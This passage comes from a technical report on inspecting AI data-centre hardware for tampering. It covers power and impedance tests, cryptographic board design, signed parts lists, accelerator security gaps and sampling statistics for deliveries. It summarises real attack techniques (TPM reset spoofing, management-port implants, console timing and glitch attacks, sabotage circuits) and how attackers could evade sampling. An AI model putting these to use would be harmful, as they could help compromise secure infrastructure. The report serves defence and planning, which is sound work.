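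The method's main strength is speed. Recording 2,000 traces took minutes, training took tens of minutes on an ordinary processor, and scoring a new trace takes almost no time. An inspector could also average many traces from one device, which should make a consistent change like the flipped bit easier to distinguish from noise. But each model works for only one type of chip running one program, and a new firmware version or clock setting may require retraining.

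### Measuring a board through its power supply

Electrical tests are more promising for boards than for chips, since an implant is a larger part of a board than a Trojan is of a chip. Most components on a board share a power delivery network, which runs from the voltage regulator through copper planes and capacitors to the chips. A part that takes power from this network changes the network's impedance.

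An instrument called a vector network analyser measures this by sending in a sine wave and recording how much comes back. If *S*₁₁ is the reflected share of the wave and *Z*₀ the impedance of the cable, usually 50 ohms, the network's impedance is

*Z* = *Z*₀ (1 + *S*₁₁) / (1 − *S*₁₁).

The instrument repeats this at many frequencies. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains that each component affects its own frequency range. Roughly, the large capacitors on the board dominate at low frequencies, the small ceramic ones at higher frequencies, and the package and die at higher frequencies still. One sweep could therefore reveal a substituted chip or an added part, and the frequency at which the measurement changes hints at the location of the alteration.

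The reference can come from a trusted board or from a calculation. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) examines calculated references and shows in a simulation how each component contributes to the reflection and how extra capacitors change it. A calculated reference would let a buyer detect a change made to every board at the factory, if the maker shares the design.

Measuring at several points covers more of the board. *PDNPulse* (2022) sends a signal into the power network at one point and measures what arrives at another. It contrasts this with tests that use a particular data line, which can find only changes attached to that line. An implant powered by the data line or a battery might have little effect on the power network, so the two approaches cover different attacks.

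Reflections can also locate a change along a single track. A pulse travels about 15 cm per nanosecond in a circuit board, and part of it bounces back wherever the impedance changes, such as where someone has soldered on a wire. If the pulse rises in 50 picoseconds, the tester can distinguish features about 4 mm apart.

In *Testing Complex Circuits with Radio-Frequency Reflectometry*, Moreno, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used reflected signals to test electronic units for cars, up to complete control units. They found defects using only a few test points, including defects in areas that ordinary tests can't reach, and demonstrated that the method can also detect malicious alterations. A car's control unit is much simpler than a server, but it is closer to one than a bare test board is, because it is a finished commercial product with all its parts in place.

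It is hard to say how good these board tests are. Harrison and colleagues complain that researchers usually report which test cases they detected, and that most choose their own cases. One team may add a large capacitor and another a fine wire, and nobody knows how either compares with what a real attacker would do. Harrison and colleagues also know of no comprehensive study of how much measurements vary because of manufacturing or the environment. Without such a study, a detection rate has no reliable false alarm rate to go with it. They would like researchers to measure the physical disturbance an attack causes, such as the capacitance a probe adds, and then the probability of detecting a disturbance of that size.

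A test that detects ten out of ten implants on one board may detect only 5% of implants across a thousand boards if the normal differences between boards are larger than the change an implant causes.

### Would any of this work on an accelerator?

These experiments used simulated circuits, a microcontroller, small FPGAs and boards, and car electronics. None used a server processor or an AI accelerator, and there appears to be no published trial on an accelerator.

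The main obstacle to detecting a backdoor by measuring power is its small size. If the 1,341-gate backdoor switched every gate two billion times per second, at one femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per switch, it would use 2.7 milliwatts. That is one part in 370,000 of the 1,000 watts an accelerator draws at full load. Senevirathne and colleagues found a limit of 3% of peak power, which would be 30 watts for this accelerator.

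The measurement is also harder. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at about 0.8 volts draws about 1,250 amperes. Even a resistor of 0.1 milliohms in the supply line, far smaller than the one on a microcontroller test board, would turn 156 watts into heat. The regulators on the board can report the current without an extra resistor, but usually far too slowly to show single clock cycles. Capacitors around the chip also smooth out fast changes in current before they reach any sensor on the board.

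Impedance tests have a similar problem. An accelerator's power network needs an extremely low impedance at low frequencies, perhaps 0.1 milliohm, or the voltage would collapse whenever the load jumped. A network with such low impedance reflects almost all of a test wave sent through a 50-ohm cable. A 10% change in the impedance would alter *S*₁₁ by about four parts in ten million, compared with four parts in a thousand on a 1-ohm network. Measuring between two points, as in *PDNPulse*, is much better suited to such low values. The impedance also rises at higher frequencies, where the package and the die affect the measurement, so a reflection test may still work there.

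Radio backscattering needs a probe close to the silicon, but an accelerator runs under a metal heat sink and often a metal lid. A technician could remove both and run the chip at low power, with a fixed clock and a simple repeated task. This is feasible for a sample, but would be slow and risky for every accelerator in a data centre. Sensors inside the chip work without removing these parts. Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik designed one that measures the power network from the die outwards and can stay on during operation, but the chipmaker has to include it.

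A graphics processor contains many copies of the same processing core, often more than a hundred, so an inspector could run a test program on one core at a time and compare the cores. This would come close to the last row of the worked example, and it needs no trusted chip. It would miss a Trojan that the foundry put into every core, and it would not test circuits that appear only once on the chip, such as the one that checks firmware signatures. An attacker would probably choose one of those circuits. The idle parts of the chip would also still leak tens of watts during the test, so the inspector would have to subtract a large and changing background.

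Electrical fingerprints look more practical for the small chips around the accelerator. The microcontrollers that manage a server board's power, cooling and start-up are much more like the chip that Thummala and colleagues tested than an accelerator is. They draw little power, run simple programs and are made in many identical copies. A board maker could test them before soldering them on, while a technician can still measure each one's current separately.

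## Can design reduce what has to be inspected?

The tests described so far search a finished machine for changes. Designers can narrow that search by using cryptography so that a part added to the board gains the attacker nothing, or by building a critical device from parts large enough to inspect. Cryptography works well against implants on boards, but it assumes that the chips are sound, and that is the hardest thing for inspectors to check.

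### Treating the board as hostile

Harrison and colleagues argue that much research on finding board implants addresses attacks that ordinary security design can already stop. They recommend a design in which a trusted chip treats everything outside it as potentially hostile.

Processors use secret keys to prove their identity to each other, and they reject a substitute that lacks the right key. They encrypt data before it leaves the chip and add a code that reveals any change. An implant on the wire can then read only encrypted data, and the receiving chip rejects anything the implant alters. Each processor also checks a digital signature on its firmware before running it. The processor limits which parts of memory a device can reach if the device can't prove its identity.

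An encrypted connection gives the same protection whether an implant is a millimetre wide or buried between two layers of the board. Judging an X-ray test, however, requires knowing the implant's size and position.

Trammell Hudson's implant, which altered a management controller's firmware as it loaded, would fail against a controller that checked signatures. So would the implant that Bloomberg reported, if it worked the same way. But Hudson also described an easier attack, in which an implant on the controller's maintenance port waits for the controller to start, imitates someone pressing "Enter", and gets full control. Signatures wouldn't help, because the firmware is genuine. The port should also require a password, which designers tend to leave out when they assume that only trusted people can touch the machine.

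### What the review of attacks found

Harrison and colleagues sorted the fifty-odd attacks in their review, some real and some only proposed by researchers, into six classes of vulnerability. They don't give totals, but their summary table has 39 entries, some of which cover several attacks. The counts below add up to more than 39 because some entries belong to more than one class.

| Class | What the designers failed to do | Entries |
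|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that stored code or data is genuine | 14 |
| 2 | Encrypt secrets outside the chip | 8 |
| 3 | Authenticate a connected component | 5 |
| 4 | Check incoming data for changes | 8 |
| 5 | Restrict untrustworthy devices | 5 |
| 6 | Nothing: security design can't help | 9 |

Better design could have prevented everything in 29 of the 39 entries. It could have prevented part of the harm in two more and none in seven. The remaining entry is Bloomberg's, which gives too little detail to classify. (One of the 29, on debugging connections left active, has no single class and isn't in the counts above.)

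These counts are a poor guide to the attacks a well-designed server would face, because most of the systems in the review had little or no protection against board attacks, and attackers usually choose the easiest method. Against a well-protected board, they would move to class 6 or to the chips.

Good design is also hard to get right, as Microsoft's game consoles show. The first Xbox sent an encryption key across the board unencrypted because its designers assumed that amateurs couldn't read such fast signals. Microsoft's replacement for a broken firmware check used an algorithm that could give the same result for different inputs. On the Xbox 360, one check compared two values byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so attackers could time the failures and guess the correct value one byte at a time. Others sent a very short pulse down the reset line during the comparison, which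 made the processor treat altered software as genuine. Microsoft eventually fixed this with random delays and repeated checks.

A server buyer can't tell from a data sheet whether the maker has made similar mistakes. Specialists would have to attack a sample machine to find out. Their findings would apply to every machine of the same design, whereas an X-ray shows the condition of only one.

### What cryptography leaves exposed

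Power regulators, sensors, push-buttons and simple logic can't run cryptographic protocols, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge. In one published example, researchers added a resistor, a capacitor and a transistor to a fan controller so that the fan switched off after the circuit had run for a while. A malicious board maker could also thin a copper track so that the current wears it down until it breaks, at a roughly predictable time. Either change could disable a server without reading or altering any data. An added microphone or location beacon needs only power from the board, so encryption doesn't stop it either.

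The other gap is that an attacker could alter the chip itself. Harrison and colleagues assume that signals inside a chip are safe. They consider this reasonable for most systems because tampering with a chip is much more expensive than tampering with a board. For critical systems that a state might attack, they say defenders need protection against both. They would still secure the board, because an attacker would then have to alter a chip.

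Cryptography removes much of the need to search boards for extra parts, which inspectors do well, but they must still look for Trojans on the die, which they do badly. The defender gains overall because fewer attackers can alter a die than add parts to a board.

The boundary of the trusted chip is also less clear in an accelerator, whose package holds several dies and stacks of memory. If data passes between them unencrypted, someone at the packaging plant could add a part that reads it without changing any of the original dies. The safe assumption is that only the individual die is trustworthy, and that the connections between dies need the same protection as tracks on a board.

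### Checking a server against a signed parts list

Some manufacturers already supply cryptographic evidence of which parts they put in a server. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, the second volume of NIST's guide SP 1800-34, built a prototype that checks this evidence, using laptops and servers from Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. The details differ between makers, but the check has four main steps:

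1. At the factory, software lists the machine's parts by maker, model and, where available, serial number. The manufacturer puts the list in a certificate, links it to the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and signs it.
2. The buyer gets the certificate from the machine or the manufacturer and checks the signature.
3. Software confirms that the TPM in the machine is the one that the certificate names. Dell's servers also have to answer a challenge using a secret key that belongs to the management controller.
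4. The software scans the machine again and compares the parts it finds with the signed list.

A part with a different serial number causes a mismatch. The tools from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise can run without an internet connection, which suits the isolated network that the SL5 draft requires.

A clone can defeat step 4 by reporting the original's maker, model and serial number, which a counterfeiter who has seen the original can copy. The clone will fail only if the part has to prove its identity with a secret key, as the Seagate hard drives in the prototype do. The server sends the drive a fresh challenge, the drive signs it with its private key, and the server verifies the signature using a certificate from Seagate. The drive then reports a signed fingerprint of its firmware.

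An altered genuine chip passes even that test. If a foundry adds a Trojan to the drive's controller, the controller still receives its key from Seagate and responds correctly. The check also can't detect an implant that doesn't report itself, since the implant appears in neither the signed list nor the scan. The manufacturer makes the list after assembly, so it will record any part swapped earlier as the correct one.

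The tests by Diamond and colleagues were much easier than any of these cases. To imitate a swapped part, they gave one machine the data file of another, and in a separate test they changed the hardware of a simulated computer. The software detected both changes. They state that their work was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat the system, so it doesn't show how often the check would catch a real attacker.

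Repairs create another opportunity for tampering. When a technician replaces a part, the owner can issue a signed amendment to the certificate. A large AI data centre would need these amendments regularly, and the signing key needs as much protection as the servers because anyone who could sign an amendment could make a malicious part look legitimate.

The TPM can be a weak point if it is a separate chip on the board. It records which software has started and reports this to a remote verifier. This design assumes that the TPM and the main processor always restart together. Harrison and colleagues describe an attack that isolates the TPM's reset line, restarts only the TPM and feeds it false records, so that the verifier accepts a compromised machine. The TPM could prevent this by authenticating the processor that sends the records. Newer TPMs can encrypt and authenticate their connection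 to the processor, but as of 2018 hardly any driver software used this option.

### What current accelerators lack

The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that protect their data even if the rest of the server is compromised. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues compared this goal with commercial products, using NVIDIA's Blackwell generation as their example.

| Feature | What the draft requires | Shortfall reported in March 2026 |
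|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A built-in identity key that the server can't read, and proof of which firmware started | None specified for Blackwell |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator blocks the server's access to sensitive memory by itself | Blackwell relies on a protected area in the server's main processor |
| Code verification | The accelerator runs only signed code, down to individual operations | Blackwell relies on the main processor here too |
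| Tamper protection | It covers the computing cores and all memory that holds unencrypted data | Commercial products don't aim to resist physical attacks |

The accelerator depends on the main processor for memory isolation, so inspection has to establish that both chips are sound. An operator who trusts the accelerator but can't verify the processor has no independent guarantee that the isolation works.

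Signed code isn't enough either, because an attacker may be able to combine approved operations in a way that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the accelerator controls its own memory and checks the order of its tasks without relying on the main processor. Another approach is to combine operations into larger blocks and verify in advance that no block, or combination of blocks, can leak data. This can work without the chipmaker's help but may be more complicated for the operator.

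An operator can't add the missing hardware to chips it already owns. The draft advises AI companies to give chipmakers their requirements while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, because such features take years to develop. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

It also calls for operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that memory isolation blocks the server, attestation produces valid proofs and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can find design mistakes, but they would miss a Trojan that disables the protections only after a rare trigger, for the same reason that ordinary functional tests do.

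### Building from parts large enough to inspect

Arms-control researchers have tried doing without complex chips. To verify that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, inspectors need a measuring device that both sides trust. The host country fears that the device will reveal the weapon's design, while the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to give a false result. Neither side can rule out hidden circuits in a chip with millions of tiny transistors.

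In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues therefore built the signal-processing part of such a device from about 500 discrete components, mostly resistors, capacitors, diodes and single transistors. It has no firmware or programmable parts. An inspector can X-ray each component, cut it open or test it on a bench, and compare it with the published circuit. Many of the components are common types that anyone can buy, so genuine samples for comparison are easy to find.

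The device sends a pulse of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, and each uranium isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the number arriving within a chosen time window depends on which isotopes are present. To measure the time, the circuit charges a capacitor with a constant current. After time *t*, the voltage is

*V* = *It* / *C*,

where *I* is the current and *C* the capacitance. Two comparators open the window when the voltage reaches one threshold and close it at another. An amplifier passes the detector's signals only while the window is open and sends the rest to ground. A row of lights then shows the count in binary.

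Only that amplifier's 15 components carry the raw signals that could reveal the weapon's design, so inspectors know to examine those components most closely. In a demonstration, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

The design makes inspection feasible but does not remove the need for it. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out how many parts to destroy for testing or how often to repeat the checks, and their argument doesn't cover the detector, cables or power supply.

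In a data centre, this approach could suit devices with one simple job, such as a switch that detects an open case or a relay that cuts the power. More ambitiously, it could enforce the limit that Thiergart and colleagues want on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. The limit has to be physical so that an intruder who controls all the software still can't remove a whole model fast enough to be useful.

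A filter made from a few coils and capacitors could enforce one. The most data that a filtered line can carry, in bits per second, is

*R* = *B* · log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies it passes and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With *B* at 100 kHz and a ratio of 1,000, the limit is about 1 megabit per second, and a model of one terabyte would take about three months to leave. A real filter lets through a little of the higher frequencies, so the designer would need several stages and a safety margin. An inspector could check all of it with an X-ray and a signal generator. The limit would be worthless if the machines had any other way to send data out.

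The approach can't replace anything that needs a lot of memory or fast computation, such as accelerators, main processors and network encryption devices. If each of an accelerator's hundred billion transistors were a separate part occupying one square centimetre, the circuit would cover ten square kilometres.

Older chips offer a compromise. Kowitt and colleagues mention a proposal to use computers from the 1980s for warhead verification because their circuits are simpler and larger. A server maker could similarly check firmware signatures with a chip made on an old process node, such as 130 nm, where inspectors have a reasonable chance of counting the logic gates by shining infrared light through the back. The designer could also leave out cells that look alike under an electron microscope. This chip would make the start-up checks easier to trust, but it couldn't reveal a Trojan in the accelerator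 next to it.

### Main defence or a way to fill the gaps?

Throughout *The Big Hack Explained*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020) emphasise that protecting circuit boards requires new visual inspection techniques. Harrison and colleagues would begin with cryptographic design and use inspection for what the design can't protect, or as insurance against mistakes. They say that if a defender can afford only one, design is the right choice against most attacks seen so far. Mark Tehranipoor co-authored both papers, so they probably differ more in priorities than on the facts.

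Server makers have strong reasons to put design first. They need signed firmware anyway to stop remote attacks, and one good design protects every machine they sell. It is also easier to estimate what an attacker would need to break a well-studied cipher than the chance that an X-ray misses an implant, for which there is hardly any data.

An operator that has already ordered its servers can't redesign them. If their management controllers don't verify firmware and their accelerators depend on the main processor, the operator can still inspect them. Even with better servers, it would need inspection to guard against sabotage and as a backup in case the cryptography is faulty. But it could devote less time to searching for implants on encrypted connections and more to inspecting power and cooling circuits, which can't authenticate themselves, and the chips that every other protection relies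 on.

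## How many machines must be inspected before first use?

An operator that receives 10,000 servers can't examine each one as closely as a laboratory would. How many it needs to inspect depends on how many an attacker altered. A few hundred inspections will probably reveal tampering that affects one machine in a hundred. To find a single altered server, the operator has to check nearly all of them.

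### The chance of picking a tampered machine

Suppose *N* machines arrive, *k* of them are tampered, and an inspector picks *n* at random. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of them contain only clean machines. The chance that the sample includes at least one tampered machine is therefore

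*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

With one tampered machine, this is simply *n*/*N*. If the test recognises a tampered machine only with probability *D*, a close approximation is

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *Dn*/*N*)ᵏ,

because the inspector has a chance of *n*/*N* of picking any given tampered machine and a chance of *D* of then recognising it. For 10,000 machines, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes the following number of inspections.

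| Tampered machines | Inspections with a perfect test | Inspections with a test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 | about 590 |
| 10 | 2,588 | about 5,180 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible: inspecting all 10,000 gives 50% |

The number of machines to inspect depends mostly on the share that have been tampered with and hardly at all on the size of the delivery. If 1,000 machines in a delivery of 100,000 have been tampered with, inspecting 298 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one has, the operator needs to inspect 95,000 for the same chance.

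Sampling works well for detecting tampering that affects a factory's entire output. If every board carries the same change, inspecting one can reveal it, provided that the test can detect the change and the board is compared with a reference from outside that factory. Because so few machines need testing, the operator can use even the slowest test, including one that destroys the machine.

Sampling is nearly useless when an attacker targets one server, because a sample of 294 has only a 2.9% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the sample size can also alter few enough machines that the sample will probably miss them all. If they alter five, the chance of this is 86%.

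*P* is the chance of discovering that tampering has happened, not of finding every tampered machine. If 100 machines have been tampered with, a sample of 294 will contain about three of them, and the other 97 or so will go into service unless the operator acts on the discovery. Having one tampered machine to examine makes the rest much easier to find, because inspectors then know what to look for and can often design a quick check for that change.

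The formula also assumes that the inspector picks at random from the machines that the operator will use. In *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), its procedure for testing parts from unauthorised dealers, the defence electronics company Curtiss-Wright tells purchasers to make sure that the tested parts are the same ones the dealer delivers. A dishonest supplier that chooses the sample can pass any test. The operator should draw the sample itself, after delivery, and tell nobody in advance which machines it will take.

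### Most alarms will be false

If sampling can't find one altered server, the alternative is to test all 10,000. Suppose the test has a detection rate *D* of 90% and a false alarm rate *F* of 1%. The share of flagged machines that are really tampered is

*Dk* / (*Dk* + *F*(*N* − *k*)).

If one machine in 10,000 has been tampered with, a test that catches 90% of tampered machines and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag about 100 good machines and has a 90% chance of flagging the tampered one. A flagged machine therefore has only about a 0.9% chance of having been tampered with (0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99)). If 100 of the machines had been tampered with, the same test would flag about 90 of them and 99 good ones, so nearly half of the flagged machines would have been tampered with. The results differ because tampering is a hundred times rarer in the first case, not because the test is less accurate.

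Inspectors need the false alarm rate for a whole machine, but experiments usually report it for one part. A server board has around ten components with firmware. If inspectors test each one separately at a 1% false alarm rate, and the errors are independent, they will flag at least one part in 9.6% of clean servers, or about 960 in 10,000 instead of 100. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per part brings the number back to about 100, but inspectors will then miss more tampered parts.

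In the power test by Thummala and colleagues, allowing a 5% false alarm rate instead of 1% raised the detection rate for the combined firmware changes by only 3.9 percentage points. For 10,000 devices, that would add 400 false alarms and only slightly improve the chance of catching one tampered device. The researchers advise choosing the threshold according to how many flagged devices the laboratory can follow up.

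### A quick test for every machine, slower tests for a few

Thummala and colleagues propose screening in stages. Functional checks and boundary scan reject the obviously faulty parts, the power test covers the rest, and only flagged parts go on to X-rays or destructive analysis. They think screening is most practical where buyers receive parts, because test equipment is already there.

Suppose the closer test also has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and that its errors are independent of the first test's. If one of 10,000 machines has been tampered with, the results at each stage are as follows.

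| Stage | Machines tested | Good machines flagged | Chance that the tampered one is still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Closer test on flagged machines | About 101 | 1 | 81% |
| Teardown of those still flagged | About 2 | 0, if the teardown never errs | 81% |

The operator loses one good machine and runs about 100 slow tests instead of 10,000. But the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because a tampered machine is caught only if it fails both tests.

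The assumption that the two tests make independent errors is weak. If the first test flags a good server because its factory used a different capacitor, the second may flag it for the same reason. Choosing tests that measure different things, such as a power recording followed by an X-ray, helps.

Staged screening also can't catch what the first stage misses. If the quick test is a photograph of the board, machines with a Trojan on a die will pass and won't reach the laboratory. An operator should send some unflagged machines to the closer test as well. Testing about 330, picked at random, would give a 95% chance of catching a change that affects 1% of the machines, if the closer test detects it nine times out of ten. The operator should also take apart a few chips from each production batch to look for changes in the masks, since neither of the first two stages can find those.

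### Inspecting the critical machines first

Some machines warrant the closer test even if nothing has flagged them. A server that holds signing keys or controls the management network could give an attacker access to thousands of others. If there are 50 such machines, the operator can inspect all of them with its best non-destructive methods.

It can make this more effective by waiting until after delivery to choose at random which 50 machines will do these jobs. An attacker who altered one of the 10,000 in transit then has a 0.5% chance that it ends up in a critical role. To have an even chance of getting at least one into such a role, the attacker must alter about 140, and a random sample of 294 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of those. Random assignment therefore forces an attacker who needs only one critical machine to alter so many that sampling is likely to detect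 the tampering.

Random assignment doesn't help when thousands of machines do the same sensitive job. In a large AI cluster, many accelerators hold part of the model's weights, and access to any one of them may be enough for an attacker. Random assignment also offers no protection if the critical machines are a special hardware model, because an attacker can identify them from their shipping labels.

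### What each test takes

The experiments and instruments described earlier imply very different times for one item.

| Test | Time for one item | Does the part survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiograph | Often seconds, plus handling | Yes, within its dose limit |
| Power recordings from a microcontroller | Minutes | Yes |
| Acoustic microscopy of a chip | Minutes | Usually, but it has to go into liquid |
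| Infrared image of an exposed accelerator die | Just over an hour | Yes |
| CT of an 11 by 16 inch board, with pixels of about 50 µm | Nearly nine days | Yes, within its dose limit |

CT scanning 294 such boards at nine days each would take one scanner about seven years. Imaging an entire accelerator die takes years with an electron microscope and far longer with ptychography, so neither method can be used to routinely check deliveries.

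Published estimates of how long the slow methods take are rough. Thummala and colleagues give "days to weeks" per device in their introduction but "hours to days" in their results. The difference probably reflects how much of the part the laboratory examines. Curtiss-Wright specifies 45 minutes at 105 °C for its heated solvent test, which reveals whether someone has resurfaced a package.

Prices vary at least as much. Thummala and colleagues call the forensic methods expensive but give no figure. Joe FitzPatrick's range for a thorough search starts at $100,000 per board. At that price, searching 294 boards would cost $29 million and searching 10,000 would cost $1 billion, which is as much as the SL5 draft assumes its attacker can spend. These totals exclude the cost of the servers destroyed.

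Waiting may cost more than testing. If a server costs $300,000 and stays in use for five years, each month that 10,000 of them wait for inspection wastes about $50 million of their useful life. An operator can avoid most of this loss by inspecting each shipment as it arrives and installing the machines that pass. A NASA plan for its Langley Research Center, in force since January 2025, requires buyers to include inspections and tests in the total cost when they compare offers. This makes sense for servers too, because a cheaper supplier's machines may need much more checking.

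### Sampling rules written for counterfeits

Parts buyers have used statistical sampling for decades. In the method NIST's statistics handbook describes, the buyer chooses a share of bad items, called the lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), and uses a sampling plan that will very rarely accept a batch that bad. *LTPD*, a reference page for the semiconductor industry, gives a table based on two military specifications. Under that table, a buyer who accepts no failures and wants 90% confidence must test 45 parts to rule out a defect rate of 5%, 116 for 2%, 231 for 1% and 461 for 0.5%. The formula above gives nearly the same numbers for a large batch.

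AS6171A, the revised version of SAE's counterfeit-detection standard, takes its sample sizes from a military specification. PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit test laboratories, summarises the rules. Batches of more than 200 parts follow one table and smaller batches follow another. The rules allow no failures. If the laboratory decides that a part is suspect or counterfeit, it stops and tells the customer, who can ask for testing to resume on a larger sample or the whole batch. The laboratory starts with the tests that are cheapest, easiest and most effective.

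The amount of testing depends on the risk. Azarian (2022), who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, describes in *SAE AS6171* how a customer scores the part, its supplier and the product the part will go into to get one of five risk levels, from very low to critical. If nobody supplies a risk level, the laboratory must apply at least the moderate one. His example of a moderate test set for complex chips has ten tests, including a general visual check of the full batch, X-ray fluorescence, radiography, a look inside opened packages and a simple electrical test.

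The target confidence at this level is 65%. The standard lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, and a defect counts as under-covered if the chosen tests fall short of the target for it. Azarian says the field still needs unbiased data on how well the tests work, so the 65% is better read as a planning figure than a measured detection rate. In a separate part of the standard, SAE lets laboratories pick the tests that cover the most defects within a limit on cost and time, except at the critical level.

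Curtiss-Wright's procedure is an example of such rules in practice, although it follows a different SAE standard, AS6081. Its sample sizes apply to each date code, the marking that shows when a part was made. The last column below applies the formula for a large batch.

| Test | Parts from each date code | Share of counterfeits needed for a 90% chance of sampling one |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed visual inspection | 122 | 1.9% |
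| X-ray | 45 | 5% |
| Measuring the dimensions | 20 | 11% |
| Opening the package | 3 | 54% |
| Electron microscopy of the surface | 1 | 90% |

Opening three parts is reasonable if a dealer has relabelled an entire reel, as counterfeiters often do. But if only one part in ten is fake, all three will be genuine 73% of the time. Curtiss-Wright makes a small sample more informative in its X-ray fluorescence test by choosing three parts that looked different from one another under the microscope. A server operator could similarly send the oddest-looking boards to the slow tests.

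These sample sizes would do little to protect a delivery of 10,000 servers. If 100 of the servers had been tampered with, X-raying 45 would have a 36% chance of including at least one of them. If only one had been tampered with, the chance would be 0.45%. Azarian said in 2022 that later releases of AS6171 would cover tampered parts as well. Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, reported in April that a full update was still in progress. A new part of the standard will cover whole assemblies instead of loose components. One method designed to detect tampering, called netlist assurance, recovers a chip's circuit from the physical part and searches it for hidden or unexpected behaviour. It requires dismantling the chip, so it too will apply only to small samples.

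### The sample that the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 draft mentions a sample only for the acceptance tests of accelerators' security features, and it gives no sample size. Thiergart and colleagues specify that the physical inspections under SR-10 are for critical hardware, but they don't say whether the operator should inspect every item or only some.

| | AS6171A | SL5 draft, accelerator tests | SL5 draft, physical inspection |
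|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Counterfeit parts | Security features that don't work | Tampering |
| How many items | Tables, by size of batch | "A sample" | Left to the operator |
| Failures allowed | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| After a failure | Testing stops; the customer decides on more | Not stated | Not stated |

Not knowing how many machines to inspect matters least for the accelerator tests. Memory isolation is part of the design, so if it fails on one accelerator, it will most likely fail on every other one with the same hardware revision and firmware. Testing a few of each version should be enough to find a design flaw. The tests also leave the accelerator intact, so an operator could automate them and run them on every unit, which would catch a single accelerator that arrived with its protections switched off.

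The gap is serious for physical inspection, because an operator that X-rays three servers and one that X-rays 3,000 could both claim to follow the draft. A usable requirement would state the smallest share of tampered machines that the sample must be able to detect, the confidence level, and the test's assumed detection rate. For example, 95% confidence of finding tampering that affects 1% of machines, using a test that catches half of the tampered machines inspected, would require about 590 inspections in a delivery of 10,000. The requirement should also cover every machine in the most critical roles, because sampling would leave some of them unchecked.

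### Who is able to inspect?

The chip company and the server maker are best placed to check their own production, because they hold the design files. But they can't check what happens after the machine ships, and a customer who suspects the maker will want someone else to inspect it.

An operator without design files can still compare machines with one another or with a trusted unit. Azarian explains that under AS6171 the responsible laboratory may belong to the buyer, as long as an outside body accredits it. It can subcontract most tests but must do the visual inspection itself. An in-house laboratory would suit a data centre well, because the machines would stay under guard and not have to travel to an outside laboratory.

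Many buyers leave the inspection of finished machines to the supplier. Curtiss-Wright has detailed rules for loose parts, but it makes the manufacturers of finished circuit cards and systems fully responsible for keeping counterfeits out. These manufacturers must keep their test records in case Curtiss-Wright asks for them, but Curtiss-Wright doesn't need to approve the records before shipment. A server operator with the same policy would rely on inspections it had never seen.

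Opening a machine can lead to a warranty dispute. Thummala and colleagues argue that their power test avoids this problem because it measures current from outside and leaves the device unchanged. This is convincing for a loose microcontroller, but on a finished server board an inspector would usually have to reach one particular chip's supply line, which may mean removing or cutting something. Attestation, a check of the signed parts list, and a radiograph through the closed case are the tests least likely to cause a dispute, while removing heat sinks or lids is much more likely to cause one.

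A customer that orders thousands of servers has the bargaining power to negotiate inspection terms before buying. The purchase contract can allow the customer to open a set number of machines, specify who pays for any it destroys, and require the manufacturer to supply reference images of each board. Spare parts from brokers need testing most. NASA points out that independent distributors have no warranty agreement with the original manufacturer, so testing their parts doesn't forfeit a manufacturer's warranty.

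## How often can machines in service be inspected again?

Someone can still alter a server after it has passed inspection on arrival, for example during a repair or in transport. Repeat inspections limit how long such a change stays in place, but they take machines out of use and give more people access to them.

### What the rules leave open

NIST's control SR-10 allows random, scheduled and event-triggered inspections, but neither it nor the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets an interval for them. The draft does set intervals elsewhere, for example requiring staff to renew their access agreements every year.

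Related rules don't fill the gap. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map their draft to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's security level for cloud systems that hold secret information. But *SR-10 Inspection of Systems or Components*, a page on myctrl.tools, which reproduces security controls, gives no specific SR-10 values for that level. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft on AI data centres doesn't help either, because it leaves the supply chain, the building and the staff to a separate project.

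### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose an operator inspects every machine once per interval *T*, and each inspection recognises a tampered machine with probability *s*. If the tampering happens at a random moment, the next inspection is on average *T*/2 away. It takes 1/*s* inspections on average to recognise the change, so another 1/*s* − 1 intervals pass after the first inspection. The mean time from tampering to discovery is therefore

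*T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2).

With quarterly inspections (every 90 days), tampering that happens at a random time goes undetected for an average of 45 days if the test is perfect, and 135 days if each test has a 50% chance of catching it.

The formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding an implant. This is often untrue, because an implant hidden behind a heat sink at one inspection will still be hidden at the next. If a test always catches half of all implants and never catches the other half, the implants it catches last 45 days on average, and the rest stay until someone changes the test. Varying the X-ray angle or alternating between kinds of test makes the assumption more realistic.

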